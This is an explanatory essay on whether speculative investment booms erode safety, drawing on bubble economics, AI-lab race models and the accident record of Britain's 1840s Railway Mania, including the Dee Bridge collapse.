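# Do Speculative Investment Booms Erode Safety Practices in Emerging Technologies?

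## What counts as a boom, and what would erosion of safety look like?

A speculative boom is a period when investors put large amounts of money into an industry largely because they expect prices or future profits to keep rising. The bust is the fall in prices and funding that follows. Booms helped pay for Britain's railways in the 1840s and later for electric power, aircraft and telecom networks. Today's spending on artificial intelligence has revived interest in their effects beyond investors' gains and losses. Booms might change how much care builders take. Companies with money to spend and rivals to beat may skip tests and hire people who don't yet know the work. But the money may also let them afford good brakes and enough inspectors for the first time.

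### Booms, bubbles and busts

Economists often call the boom and the bust together a bubble, but they don't all define the term the same way. In *Boom and Bust*, a history of financial bubbles, Quinn and Turner follow the economic historian Charles Kindleberger in defining a bubble as an "upward price movement over an extended range that then implodes". This definition doesn't depend on why prices rose or whether anybody was foolish. Other writers add that prices must have diverged from fundamental value, roughly what an asset's future profits are worth today. Quinn and Turner leave out that condition because it is hard to check. They accept the drawback that, under Kindleberger's definition, nobody can be certain of a bubble until it has burst.

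They use "speculation" to mean buying an asset purely to resell it at a higher price. Some investors always do this, but a new technology can set it off on a large scale. A few firms that use the technology earn unusual profits, and their shares rise. Traders who buy whatever is rising join in, and other companies, some with little connection to the technology, sell shares while valuations are high. This continues until credit tightens, buyers run out or bad news arrives.

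The sale of new shares is the part of a boom most relevant to safety, because it gives cash to the companies that lay track or string wire. A rising share price makes shareholders richer but does not by itself fund that work. *Two Centuries of Innovations and Stock Market Bubbles* (Sorescu, Sorescu and colleagues, 2018) examined 51 major innovations introduced between 1825 and 2000. It found that the companies behind them typically raised new equity during the bubble, raising more when the bubble was bigger.

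### Can anyone call a boom irrational while it lasts?

Two economists who shared the 2013 Nobel prize disagree about whether bubbles exist in any useful sense, and Eugene Fama doubts that they do. WNIN's *What's a Bubble* (2013), a radio report, explains his reasoning. Prices combine what everyone in the market knows, so if shares were plainly too expensive, investors would stop buying and the boom would never grow out of control. Fama also thinks reporters look for people who predicted a crash only after it happens, and never check their other predictions.

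*Speculative Asset Prices* (Shiller, 2013) describes a bubble as a social epidemic. News of rising prices excites investors, and the excitement spreads from person to person along with stories that seem to justify the prices. People with real doubts buy anyway, partly out of envy, though Shiller does not think they are crazy. He also suspects that some of the dispute over bubbles is illusory, because economists have no agreed definition of the word.

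Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2018), in *Bubbles for Fama*, tested Fama's definition of a bubble as an "irrational strong price increase that implies a predictable strong decline". They found 40 cases since 1928 in which the shares of a US industry had more than doubled in two years and had also beaten the market by over 100 percentage points. A crash, meaning a fall of at least 40% within two years, followed in 21 of them. Average returns after the run-up were about the same as the market's, as Fama would expect. But the odds of a crash rose steeply with the size of the run-up, from 20% for industries that had beaten the market by 50 points to 53% at 100 points and 80% at 150. Before the 21 crashes, prices rose for another six months on average and gained a further 30%. An observer in the middle of a boom can therefore say that a crash has become likely, but not when it will come.

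A crash doesn't prove that the boom was irrational, either. In *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices*, Pástor and Veronesi (2009) model a new technology whose productivity is uncertain. Good news raises expected profits and pushes share prices up. It also makes the whole economy more likely to adopt the technology, at which point investors can no longer avoid its risks by diversifying. They demand a higher return, and prices fall. People see a bubble in hindsight partly because they study only the technologies that caught on.

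Gutierrez and Ready (*Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited*, 2026) reran that model and found that, under its standard settings, prices drop only if the modeler fixes the adoption date in advance. If adoption can happen at any time, prices rise throughout. They add that profitability fell along with prices in the dot-com crash, whereas in the model expected profits must still be rising.

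Hindsight can mislead too. British railway shares collapsed in the 1830s, but projects from that boom were succeeding a few years later (Odlyzko 2010, *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*).

We can study a boom's effect on safety without settling whether the boom was rational. We need to know when money was plentiful and when it was scarce, which historians can date fairly well. The dispute over rationality does affect which episodes to examine. Greenwood and his co-authors complain that historical accounts typically start from bubbles that burst, so the evidence should also include industries that boomed and kept growing.

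### The argument that manias do good

Some economists think society gains overall from speculative booms even when the investors don't. Morck (2021), in *Kindleberger Cycles*, starts from the fact that an inventor keeps only a small part of an invention's value. Corporate research returns roughly 10 to 15% a year to the company that pays for it and well over 40% to the economy as a whole. A company goes ahead with a project only if its own return would exceed its cost of capital. If capital costs 10%, it will turn down a project that would return 8% to the company, even if the return to the whole economy would be 45%.

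Patents and research subsidies are meant to close that gap, but Morck reviews evidence that they often work poorly. Investors also can't calculate what a truly new technology will earn, because the numbers they would need don't exist yet, so they copy people who seem to be doing well. In a mania, this copying brings so much capital into an industry that even projects a careful investor would refuse get funded. Shareholders lose their money in the crash that follows, but the technology remains, as the power grids did after the crash of 1929 ruined investors in electric power.

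Morck concedes that the trade-off gets worse when investors borrow heavily, because a crash can then bring down banks. He also concedes that few economists have tried to add up the gains and losses. He cites one attempt, a 2012 model by Lansing, in which the gains exceed the losses if the social return is more than 2.5 times the private return. A social return of 40% and a private return of 15% give a ratio of about 2.7, only slightly above that threshold. Harford (2025), in *Are bubbles good, actually?*, asked historians of bubbles about the idea and found them unenthusiastic. Quinn told him that funding railways through a bubble left Britain with an inefficiently designed network that has caused trouble ever since.

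Accidents barely figure in any of this. Morck's formula for the social return includes every side effect, good or bad, so it should cover accidents such as train wrecks. But the costs that Morck sets against the benefits are mostly financial: lost savings, bailouts, lost output and the damage that financial crises do to health and politics. Morck therefore understates the costs of booms if they also make the technology itself more dangerous, and understates the benefits if they pay for safety equipment that would otherwise have come years later.

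### Practices, outcomes and rates

Safety practice is what a firm or regulator does to prevent harm, such as testing, inspection, staffing, protective equipment and rules. A safety outcome is the harm that results, such as deaths, injuries, fires and outages. A boom erodes safety if it makes practice worse than it would have been without the boom. Outcomes are evidence of this, but often poor evidence. A company can stop inspecting its boilers and still go a year without an accident. Serious accidents are also rare enough that their number can vary a good deal by chance. On a network that averages two fatal accidents a year, each independent of the others, about one year in seven will have four or more even if practice doesn't change.

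Then there is the amount of use. Exposure is the use over which one counts harm, such as passengers carried or miles flown, and the accident rate is harm divided by exposure. Here is an invented railway:

| | Before the boom | At the peak |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Passengers carried | 10 million | 40 million |
| Deaths | 20 | 40 |
| Deaths per million passengers | 2 | 1 |

Traffic has quadrupled and deaths have doubled. Newspapers report twice as many deaths, and their readers conclude that trains are getting more dangerous. Yet a passenger who buys a ticket at the peak runs half the risk. (The choice of exposure matters as well. If the average journey also doubled in length, the death rate per mile fell to a quarter.)

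The boom could still have eroded safety despite the lower rate. Suppose a similar railway abroad grew just as fast on long-term investment, and its rate fell to 0.5. At that rate, there would have been 20 deaths in the peak year instead of 40. The boom would then appear to have caused half the deaths, even though the official tables showed safety improving that year.

### Comparisons, and what spoils them

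Three other things tend to change during a boom, which complicates the obvious test of comparing accident rates before and during it.

One confounder (an outside factor that can be mistaken for an effect of the boom) is that the technology is new, and its engineers are still learning how it fails. This is the most troublesome confounder because novelty also helps cause the boom. Quinn and Turner cite uncertainty about a technology's economic impact as one reason extravagant valuations last, and Pástor and Veronesi expect the most pronounced bubbles where uncertainty is high and adoption is fast. Novelty makes it hard for engineers to predict when a boiler will burst and for investors to judge what the boiler company is worth. Accidents and speculation would therefore rise together even if neither affected the other.

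Use is also growing. Dividing accidents by exposure corrects for the amount of traffic but not for the kind of traffic. Fast growth brings unfamiliar routes and crews in their first season, whether it is funded by speculative investment or by a company's own profits.

The remaining confounder is reporting, which usually improves as a technology becomes important. Governments appoint inspectors and require reports, and minor accidents that once went unrecorded start to be counted. Reporting can also vary with the economy. Boone and van Ours (2003), in *Cyclical fluctuations in workplace accidents*, found that in OECD countries the reported rate of workplace accidents is lower when unemployment is high or rising, while the rate of fatal accidents doesn't change with the business cycle. Their explanation, repeated in *Are recessions good for workplace safety?* (2006), is that workers who report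 an injury are more likely to lose their jobs, a risk that matters more when jobs are scarce. They studied whole economies, and a boom in one industry may work differently. Still, their finding is a good reason to measure safety by deaths rather than injuries when both are recorded, since deaths are much harder to hide.

Comparing a boom with the bust that follows keeps the technology roughly constant. But the technology is a few years more mature by the bust, and if workers report fewer of their injuries during a slump, the bust will look safer than it was. A better test compares firms with more and less money in the same year, when the state of the technology and the rules are the same for both. The results can still be misleading, because capable managers may be good at both raising money and preventing accidents, without one affecting the other.

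Looking at similar technologies that never had a boom would also help. Sorescu and colleagues found bubbles after 73% of the 51 innovations they studied, which leaves about 14 without one. But the bubbles were larger for more radical innovations, so the technologies without bubbles may have been less radical from the start.

### The delay between a decision and its accident

All of these comparisons require knowing which period an accident belongs to, and often one can't tell. James Reason uses the term *organizational accident* for a disaster whose causes reach back into management. In his model, as *Role of human factors in pediatric cardiac surgery* describes it, managers or regulators make a wrong decision that weakens an organization's defenses but may have no immediate effect. Later, someone on the front line, such as a pilot or a nurse, makes a mistake that sound defenses would have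 caught. *Causal factors and configuration paths for chemical occupational accidents*, which covers 154 cases in China, likewise describes the underlying weaknesses as cumulative and slow to take effect.

In infrastructure, years can pass between an unsafe decision and the accident it causes. According to Odlyzko, Parliament approved a record mileage of new British railways in 1846, but construction usually began about a year after approval and took several more years, and by late 1849 railway shares were at their lowest point of the decade. A bridge designed badly at the height of the boom might therefore have opened during the bust. If it then collapsed, a table sorted by year of accident would count the deaths under the bust. The opposite error can occur when a company stops replacing worn rails in a slump and has a derailment during the recovery.

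Sorting accidents by when the equipment was built, or by when a manager made the relevant decision, avoids the mistake. If the records don't allow this, evidence about practice is more useful than accident tables, because a cut to an inspection budget can be dated immediately, while any resulting accidents may come later.

### Three possible answers

If booms erode safety, testing and inspection should slip while money is plentiful, and equipment from the peak years should have more accidents for the same amount of use, even long after the boom ends.

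Busts, rather than booms, may erode safety practices. In that case, those practices should hold steady or even improve until funding runs short, and the worst cuts to staff and maintenance should come at the firms shortest of cash.

Investment booms and busts may have little effect on safety compared with a technology's novelty and regulation. If so, accident rates would fall as engineers learn and governments impose rules, at about the same pace in a boom as in a bust.

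## How could a rush of capital make a technology less safe, or safer?

A boom gives an industry more money, more companies and higher hopes of profit, and each can change how carefully people build. Much of the next few pages is plain reasoning about what happens when money and rivals arrive together. Economists have also built race models of the rivalry, in which competitors gain by finishing first but slow down when they take care. Most of the recent models are about artificial intelligence, but little of the mathematics is specific to it.

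### Routes to harm

The most discussed way a rush of capital could make a technology less safe is by raising the reward for being first. Testing takes time, so the more a company stands to gain by arriving early, the more it loses by delaying release to test. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) gives some reasons why an early lead can last: early users supply data that improves the product, and customers who have arranged their work around one supplier find it hard to leave. In the paper's model, two firms each decide whether to release a product now or test it first. Sometimes each would be willing to wait if the other did, yet both release early because each expects the other to. The paper calls this a race driven by fear of missing out. But if in-house tests are poor and the two products are similar, a firm may instead hold back and let its rival find out whether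 the product is safe.

People seem to take more risks after a rival does. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of volunteers choose in every round between safe development, which moved them one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. Unsafe choices also raised a player's own risk of a setback at the end, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The researchers had predicted safer play when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, but didn't find it. In analyses they hadn't planned in advance, the odds of an unsafe choice were nearly twice as high after the rival had just made one. Falling behind also seemed to make unsafe choices more likely, but that result was less certain, reaching statistical significance in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis.

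A boom also funds founders who could not otherwise have started a company, some of whom have never run anything dangerous. Their firms don't yet have the safety rules that older firms often developed after their own accidents.

Even a careful company may run short of people who know the work. Suppose an industry employs 1,000 trained engineers and a boom takes the total to 4,000 within two years. The original 1,000 now have to teach three newcomers each, which leaves them less time to check anything. Inspectors can also become overstretched. If ten inspectors can each visit 50 boilers a year, they can see all 500 boilers in a district annually. If the number of boilers then triples and the government hires two more inspectors, each boiler gets a visit every two and a half years. The government may struggle to hire those two, because newly funded companies want the same people and pay better.

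Fast building also makes mistakes expensive to undo. A retrofit adds safety equipment to a system already in use, and usually costs more than including the equipment from the start. Suppose a flaw in a cheap design takes three years to show up in accidents. A company that lays 100 miles of line a year will then have 300 miles to fix, and one that lays 1,000 miles a year will have 3,000. It may also have to pay for the repairs after its funding has run out. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) gives two examples of designs hurried by competition, without a speculative boom. Ford, facing a growing share of imported cars in the 1960s, planned to design and manufacture a new model in only 25 months, and Boeing rushed an updated aircraft to market to compete with Airbus.

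Finally, owners of a limited company can lose only what they invested, however much damage the company does. In a simple version of this problem from Choi and his co-authors, a single firm that can't test its product will release it if the chance that it is unsafe is below 1/(1+L), where L is the firm's liability for a disaster divided by its profit from a safe product. The firm accepts a risk of up to 10% if it would have to pay nine times its profit, but up to 50% if its liability is capped at an amount equal to its profit. A boom raises the possible gains without raising the most that owners can lose. Selling new shares has the opposite effect, because it puts more of the owners' money at stake.

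Conventional investment models assume that an investor can lose no more than the sum invested. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) drops this assumption, yet the firms in its model still race, however large the catastrophe. They do so because the catastrophe would harm the winner and the loser equally, so the loss cancels out when a firm compares winning with losing.

### Routes to safety

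Money can also buy safety equipment, spare parts and time for testing. A railway about to miss its payroll will be tempted to put off replacing worn rails, but it can replace them if it raises money by selling new shares. Economists have looked for this effect in the accident records of firms short of cash.

A company with more cash won't necessarily spend it on safety. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) models rivals who buy computing power and use it both to improve performance and to reduce danger. When the rivals are alike, more expensive computing power makes them safer if and only if extra resources raise performance faster than they raise safety. So if a boom makes inputs cheaper, safety may rise or fall. The effect also depends on who gets the money. In the same model, a firm with a large enough subsidy can afford both to win the race and to be very safe. Investors who back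 one clear leader might therefore do less harm than investors who back ten contenders equally.

Firms have a reason to protect their reputations if customers can find out which ones are careless. In the race model of *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), firms share the market in proportion to their speed, but an unsafe firm may be found out, and then it sells nothing. A firm that doubles its speed by ignoring precautions, while its equally fast rival stays safe, gets two-thirds of the market if nobody notices. With a 25% chance of exposure, its expected share falls to one half, the same as if it had been careful. This calculation leaves out what the precautions cost and any prize at the end of the race. A boom might weaken this restraint, because a company funded by investors can survive for some time without many customers.

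Customers may also pay directly for reliability. This works best when failures are frequent and easy to see. A business whose telephone line goes dead every week knows to change supplier, but a train passenger can't see whether the boiler is sound.

### An illustrative race

The following model is an illustration, with no data behind it. Two companies compete for a prize worth V, and each chooses a speed, x₁ or x₂. A company's chance of winning equals its share of the total speed, so a company going twice as fast as its rival wins two times in three. The chance of disaster is k times the average speed. A disaster wipes out the prize and costs each company a further L, which might be its existing business or its savings. The first company's expected payoff is

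(1 − k(x₁ + x₂)/2) · V · x₁/(x₁ + x₂) − L · k(x₁ + x₂)/2

By going a little faster, the company improves its odds of winning but makes a disaster more likely. It does best at the speed where the two effects balance:

V · x₂/(x₁ + x₂)² = k(V + L)/2

The companies are identical, so look for a result in which both choose the same speed and neither could gain by changing its own. Economists call this a symmetric Nash equilibrium. Setting both speeds to x gives

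x = V/(2k(V + L)), and a chance of disaster of kx = V/(2(V + L))

If k = 1 and the prize equals the further loss, each company chooses a speed of 0.25 and the chance of disaster is 25%. If a boom then raises the prize to four times that loss, speed rises to 0.4 and the chance of disaster to 40%. Still larger prizes would push the chance of disaster toward 50%.

Suppose instead that L is always half of V. The chance of disaster is then one in three whether the prize is a million dollars or a trillion, because V cancels out. In this model, a boom raises risk only when potential losses don't keep pace with potential gains.

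Whether potential losses keep pace with the prize probably depends on the company. An established railway already has lines and customers, and a boom that raises the value of new lines may raise the value of old ones too. A start-up has little to lose besides the prize, and its owners can lose no more than they invested, however much damage it causes. The model therefore suggests that booms do most of their harm through new companies with great prospects and few assets. Comparing old and new firms in the same boom could test this. More entrants also raise the danger directly. With n companies, the chance of disaster becomes (n − 1)/n × V/(V + L), so adding a third company raises it from 25% to 33% when V equals L.

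Another oddity is that the chance of disaster doesn't depend on k. If engineers halve the danger at any given speed, both companies go twice as fast and the danger is unchanged. Real companies are unlikely to offset an improvement exactly, but they may well offset part of it by going faster.

The model leaves out a lot. In it, finishing sooner helps a company only by taking the prize from its rival, and helps no one else, so two companies that could trust each other would move very slowly. The companies also choose only their speed and never run short of cash, so the model cannot include any of the ways more capital could make a technology safer.

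### How rivals and information change the risk

The best-known published race model, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013 report; 2016 journal article), has n teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws a capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is capability minus safety, and the highest score always wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, where e measures "enmity", or how much a team minds losing. A disaster is worth 0 to every team.

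What the teams know changes how they play. If no team knows even its own capability, they all choose the same safety level, μ/(en), or complete safety if that comes to more than 1. If each team knows only its own capability, the weak ones take risks to make up for it. If everyone knows everything, the leader can afford only as much safety as its lead over the second team allows, so a close race is dangerous. With e = 1 and μ = 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

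| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger, except when teams know only their own capability and μ is high. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to come first when there are more teams. With e = 0.5 and μ = 5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3% to 1.3%.

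Armstrong and colleagues fix the value of winning at 1, so their model can't directly show what happens when the prize grows. A boom could still change the model's other variables. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which applies the model to companies, ties enmity (e) to the strength of the first-mover advantage and counts money as part of capability. If investors reward the leader and abandon the rest, e and the risk both rise. If money lets teams buy speed they would otherwise have gained by skimping on safety, μ rises and the risk falls.

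The result on information is less robust than the result on rivals. In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) let luck affect who wins, so the best score doesn't always win. In their model, learning about a rival can make the race safer, because rivals who discover that they are far apart compete less, although those who discover that they are close cut corners. Public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when a small lead nearly decides the race.

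Safety also depends on whether competitors can respond to each other. The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose once and can't react to their rivals. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up or pause at any moment while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. Danger arises only when the leading firm gets ahead of that knowledge, and a disaster ends both firms' profits for good. Both firms race when the danger is low, but racing is no longer an equilibrium when it is high, and the firms can then hold each other back out of self-interest. Secrecy makes this mutual restraint harder, because a firm that hides its progress can build up a lead before its rival reacts.

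Fudenberg and Koh also find that firms are more willing to pause when they put more weight on distant profits. If cheap capital makes companies more patient, booms could improve safety this way, and busts could damage it. But in their model, safety knowledge improves at the same rate regardless of spending, so a boom can't pay for better safety research.

### More money for each firm

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) contains the published model closest to a surge of capital. In its model, firms trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people across a wide range of mental tasks, divide limited resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same total among more firms moves resources from safety to speed. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it makes a catastrophe more likely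 depends on the number of firms.

Below a critical number of firms, each expects to gain from reaching AGI despite the danger, and extra money can make them safer. Above that number, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. Dziuda explains in an article from UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the authors work, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win.

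A speculative boom increases both the number of firms and the money each one has. Going by this model, early investment might improve safety while the field is small, but the same sum might reduce safety a few years later, after many competitors have entered. Predicting when the effect would reverse requires knowing the critical number of firms, which depends on assumptions about payoffs that nobody can measure well.

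### Splitting up the motive to race

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates three motives for speed among the labs that build the most capable general-purpose AI. First, a lab is impatient because profits are worth more if they come sooner. Second, it bears only part of the danger that its speed creates, since a catastrophe destroys every lab's value. Gan calls this the hazard externality. Third, arriving early improves its chance of beating its rivals to a commercial prize.

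Each of three labs decides what share of its computing power to put into making models more capable. It weighs one more month of delay against the drop in cumulative hazard, which is the monthly rate of catastrophe added up over the whole period. Under a common rule for all labs, an extra month is worthwhile if it lowers that total by 0.0025, enough to pay for impatience. A racing lab requires 0.083. Impatience accounts for 0.0025 of this, the hazard externality for 0.005 and the contest for the remaining 0.075. (Greater patience therefore wouldn't help much here: halving the discount rate would lower the racing lab's threshold only to 0.079.) Gan then removes the motives one at a time:

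| Motives at work | Computing power used for capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All three | 50% | 75% |
| No contest | 0.33% | 12% |
| No hazard externality | 3.1% | 33% |
| Impatience only (common rule) | 0.06% | 6% |

Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. Removing it after the hazard externality closes only 39%, because the two motives multiply each other. Averaged over the two orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap. If the race starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, that average falls to 44%, and the externality accounts for the larger share.

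These percentages depend heavily on the inputs. The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would choose to spend 50% on research, which partly built in a strong contest. The sensitivity tests are more informative about booms. With the strength of the contest held fixed, the chance of catastrophe is 49% when the prize makes up a quarter of the industry's final value, 75% when it makes up half and 81% when it makes up three-quarters. The labs get the remaining value whether or not they win the prize, provided there is no catastrophe. If a boom doubled that value along with the prize, each lab's payoff would double and its choice wouldn't change, as in the illustrative race when L grows in proportion to V.

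The labs in Gan's model also offset part of any safety improvement by going faster. If safety research became 25% more productive, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63% at the old pace, but only to 66% once the labs sped up.

The model can't show the effect of the money itself. Computing power grows at the same rate whatever investors do, and labs can't choose to spend more on safety, although Gan tries out higher levels of safety spending. The model also leaves out income from customers along the way and losses to people outside the labs. Each lab picks one research share and keeps it, so it can't slow down in response to a rival slowing down.

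### When competition raises safety spending

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) reaches what looks like the opposite conclusion for companies that buy an AI model and use it in their own products. For example, travel agencies' chatbots might give customers bad legal advice. These mistakes cost an agency money through fines or a damaged reputation, and it can pay for extra training to make them rarer. Fewer mistakes lower its costs, which lets it sell more, partly by taking business from the other agencies. Because it doesn't take their losses into account, it spends more on safety than would maximize the agencies' combined profits.

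Companies also compete for business here, but safety helps them win it. Extra training costs the agency money but doesn't set it back in a race, and most of the damage from a mistake falls on the company that made it. In *Racing to the Precipice*, by contrast, safety lowers a team's score and a disaster hurts everyone equally.

Whether competing firms aim for "more" safety also depends on the benchmark. Tsoy's formulas include a measure of how similar the companies' products are and another of how quickly training reduces mistakes. If these are set to 0.5 and 1 for illustration, two competing firms aim for a safety level 15% above the one that would maximize industry profits, and five firms aim 53% above it. Yet the five firms' target is 17% lower than the two firms' target, because each sells less and has less to gain from avoiding mistakes. A larger market raises the target, which doubles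 with four times as many customers. A boom could therefore raise safety spending if it brings in buyers, but lower it if it brings in only competitors.

The company that supplies the AI model may spend too little on making it safer, because safety training helps every buyer but the supplier has to bargain over its fees and collects only part of the benefit. Tsoy also leaves out catastrophic risks, assumes that no firm can use AI to drive the others out of the market, and excludes harm to consumers from the main measures of profit and welfare. These simplifications are reasonable for a chatbot that misquotes a cancellation policy, but less so for a railway, where a crash can kill people before they can switch to another company and the first company to build a line may keep the route for decades.

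## Did Britain's Railway Mania make train travel more dangerous?

The British government was already counting railway accidents when investment surged during the Railway Mania of the 1840s. Its counts don't show trains becoming deadlier during the boom. Injuries rose steeply in 1850 and 1851, after funding had run out, but cheap excursion trains became more common in the same years and may explain much of the rise.

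### From share prices to track

According to Quinn and Turner's *Democratising Speculation* (2020), railway shares more than doubled in price between 1843 and the autumn of 1845, and by then promoters had put 562 new schemes before Parliament. Companies needed an Act of Parliament to build a line. In 1846 alone, Parliament passed 270 railway Acts, which authorized 4,538 miles of track and £132.6 million in shares and loans, when the whole country had only about 2,500 miles open. The Acts of 1850 authorized just eight miles. These totals come from the *Report to the Lords of the Committee of Privy Council for Trade* for 1858 by Captain Douglas Galton, a government railway official.

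The best-known index of railway shares fell 64%, from 167.9 in mid-1845 to 60.5 at the end of 1849. Odlyzko (2012), in *The Railway Mania*, attributes the losses mainly to new lines that cost more and earned less than promoters had forecast, and secondarily to fraud. Researchers still disagree about whether investors were foolish. Campbell (2012), in *Myopic Rationality in a Mania*, argues that they priced the shares sensibly on short-term forecasts and that their only failure was not seeing further ahead.

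Construction ran years behind the share market. Companies opened the most track in 1848 (1,182 miles), when share prices had been falling for three years. They still raised £33.2 million that year and £29.6 million in 1849, but only £10.5 million in 1850. The bust began for investors in late 1845, but it probably did not affect managers' decisions about how many signalmen to employ until around 1849 or 1850.

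### What an inspector could do

Parliament gave the Board of Trade, the government department for commerce, its first railway inspectors in 1840. They mostly gave advice, but they could also inspect lines, collect figures on accidents and take companies to court for breaking the law. From 1842 they could postpone the opening of a line they thought unsafe, but once the line had opened, the company could run it as it liked. After an accident the inspectors had a right to examine the scene, but they could inquire further only if the company cooperated.

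The advice may have worked. In the eight months from August 1840, there were 17 collisions in which one train or engine overtook another on the same line. In the next nine months there were five. In their report for 1841, reprinted in The Peel Web's *Railway accidents*, officials said the fall was too great to be chance. They credited the inspectors' suggestions, which included fixed signals at stations, better tail lamps, and timetables for goods trains as well as passenger trains. If the risk had stayed the same, a drop this large would happen by chance only about once in 250 times. But the officials were assessing their own advice, and they probably chose the dividing month after seeing the figures, which exaggerates the contrast. Railway staff were also gaining experience, which could explain part of the fall.

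During the boom the inspectors' work grew much faster than their numbers could. Companies opened 196 miles of new line in 1844 and 780 in 1847, by a minister's figures in Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates. In the same debate the prime minister, Lord John Russell, said that a railway company had hired away one of the best inspectors, Captain Coddington, for more than three times his government salary. (Hansard misspells him as Codrington.)

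In 1848 an express ran into a slow local train at Bay Horse, near Lancaster, where Coddington had already told the company that its signals were inadequate. The company had done nothing. The official report, quoted in the Spectator's *Railway Safety*, also found that Preston station was far too small for its traffic. As a result, the express regularly left more than an hour late, and on the day of the collision it started behind the local train instead of ahead of it. Traffic had outgrown both the station and the signals, as one might expect in a boom. This is only one case, however, and judging the whole network requires the national returns.

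### Fewer deaths, more injuries

The most useful official figures count passengers killed or injured by "causes beyond their own control", which excludes people who jumped from moving trains. The figures for early 1847 come from a parliamentary return reproduced in The Annual Register's *Railway accidents* (2019). The 1851 figures come from a report by Captain John Simmons, another inspector, which a newspaper excerpted beside the Leader's *Shameful Railway Accident* (1852). The later rates come from Galton.

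| Period | Killed | Injured | Passengers (millions) | Killed per million | Injured per million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January to June 1847 | 14 | 48 | 23.1 | 0.61 | 2.1 |
| 1850 | – | about 174 | 72.9 | – | 2.4 |
| 1851 | 19 | 355 | 85.4 | 0.22 | 4.2 |
| 1852 | – | – | – | 0.11 | 4.2 |
| 1853 | – | – | – | 0.35 | 2.8 |
| 1854 | – | – | – | 0.10 | 3.0 |
| 1855 | – | – | – | 0.08 | 2.7 |
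| 1856 | 8 | 282 | 129.3 | 0.06 | 2.2 |
| 1857 | 25 | 631 | 139.0 | 0.18 | 4.5 |
| 1858 | 26 | 419 | 139.2 | 0.19 | 3.0 |

(The 1850 figure for injuries is worked back from Simmons's statement that they rose by 104% the following year.)

Between early 1847 and 1851, deaths per passenger fell by almost two-thirds while injuries per passenger doubled. The fall in deaths is based on small numbers, 14 deaths in early 1847 and 19 in 1851. If each death were independent, these counts would be consistent with underlying rates of 0.3 to 1.0 per million passengers in early 1847 and 0.13 to 0.35 in 1851. Those ranges barely overlap, which suggests a real improvement. But a single crash can kill several people, so the true uncertainty is wider. In Ireland, the death rate went from zero in 1852 to 2.4 per million in 1853 and back to 0.14 in 1854, and the 1853 spike helped triple the rate for the whole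 United Kingdom that year.

Injuries are more numerous than deaths but harder to interpret, because minor ones aren't always reported. About three passengers were injured for each one killed in early 1847, compared with 19 in 1851 and 35 in 1856. Crashes are unlikely to have become that much less severe in nine years. Passengers could sue for compensation, so more of them may have learned to report minor injuries. The ratio also depends on the type of accident. Collisions caused 257 of the 282 injuries in 1856, and a collision can injure many passengers without killing any. But reporting habits usually change gradually, so they may not fully explain why injuries per passenger rose by about three-quarters from 1850 to 1851.

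The table begins when the building boom was already well under way, so it can't show whether trains had been safer before. In 1841, accidents beyond passengers' control killed 24 people and injured 72, but that year's return has no passenger total, so we can't calculate a rate. In August 1845, at the height of the share boom, The Spectator listed nine accidents on six railways and blamed nearly all of them on gross carelessness. Three weeks later it described three boilers bursting in one morning on the Great Western. Busier traffic on the old lines might explain those accidents, but hasty construction during the Mania can't, because companies had hardly started on the new lines.

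### The Dee Bridge

The best-known accident of the building boom took place on 24 May 1847. A new iron bridge over the River Dee at Chester broke under a local train, and the carriages fell into the river. Five people died, not all of them passengers. (Leaving out all five would still give a death rate of 0.39 per million for that half-year, well above the rate for 1851.)

Robert Stephenson, one of Britain's leading engineers, first planned the bridge as five arches on heavy stone piers. The riverbed seemed too weak to support them, so he changed to three spans of 98 feet. *Design Complacency* (Velez, 2013) explains that these were nearly ten feet longer than the longest existing spans of that type. Foundries couldn't cast a girder that long in one piece, so each was made of three castings bolted end to end. Cast iron withstands squeezing well but cracks easily when stretched, and a load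 stretches the underside of a girder. Stephenson therefore added bars of wrought iron, which withstands stretching better.

Simmons and a civil engineer, James Walker, investigated for the government and found that the bars went slack when the bridge bent under a train. The cast iron then had to carry the load alone, with little strength to spare. The track also rested on one side of each girder and twisted it, but the foundry had tested the girders with the weight spread evenly. Each passing train weakened the iron a little more, which engineers now call metal fatigue. Later researchers suggested that the crack started at the sharp corner of a decorative molding.

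There were warnings before the collapse. One casting cracked before the bridge opened, and Stephenson replaced it, assuming the foundry had made a bad one. Painters under the bridge measured it sagging by three to five inches when trains crossed, but apparently nobody told him. Fires had recently damaged other railway bridges, so on the afternoon of the collapse workers spread 18 tons of stone over the deck to protect the timbers from sparks, and the next train brought the bridge down.

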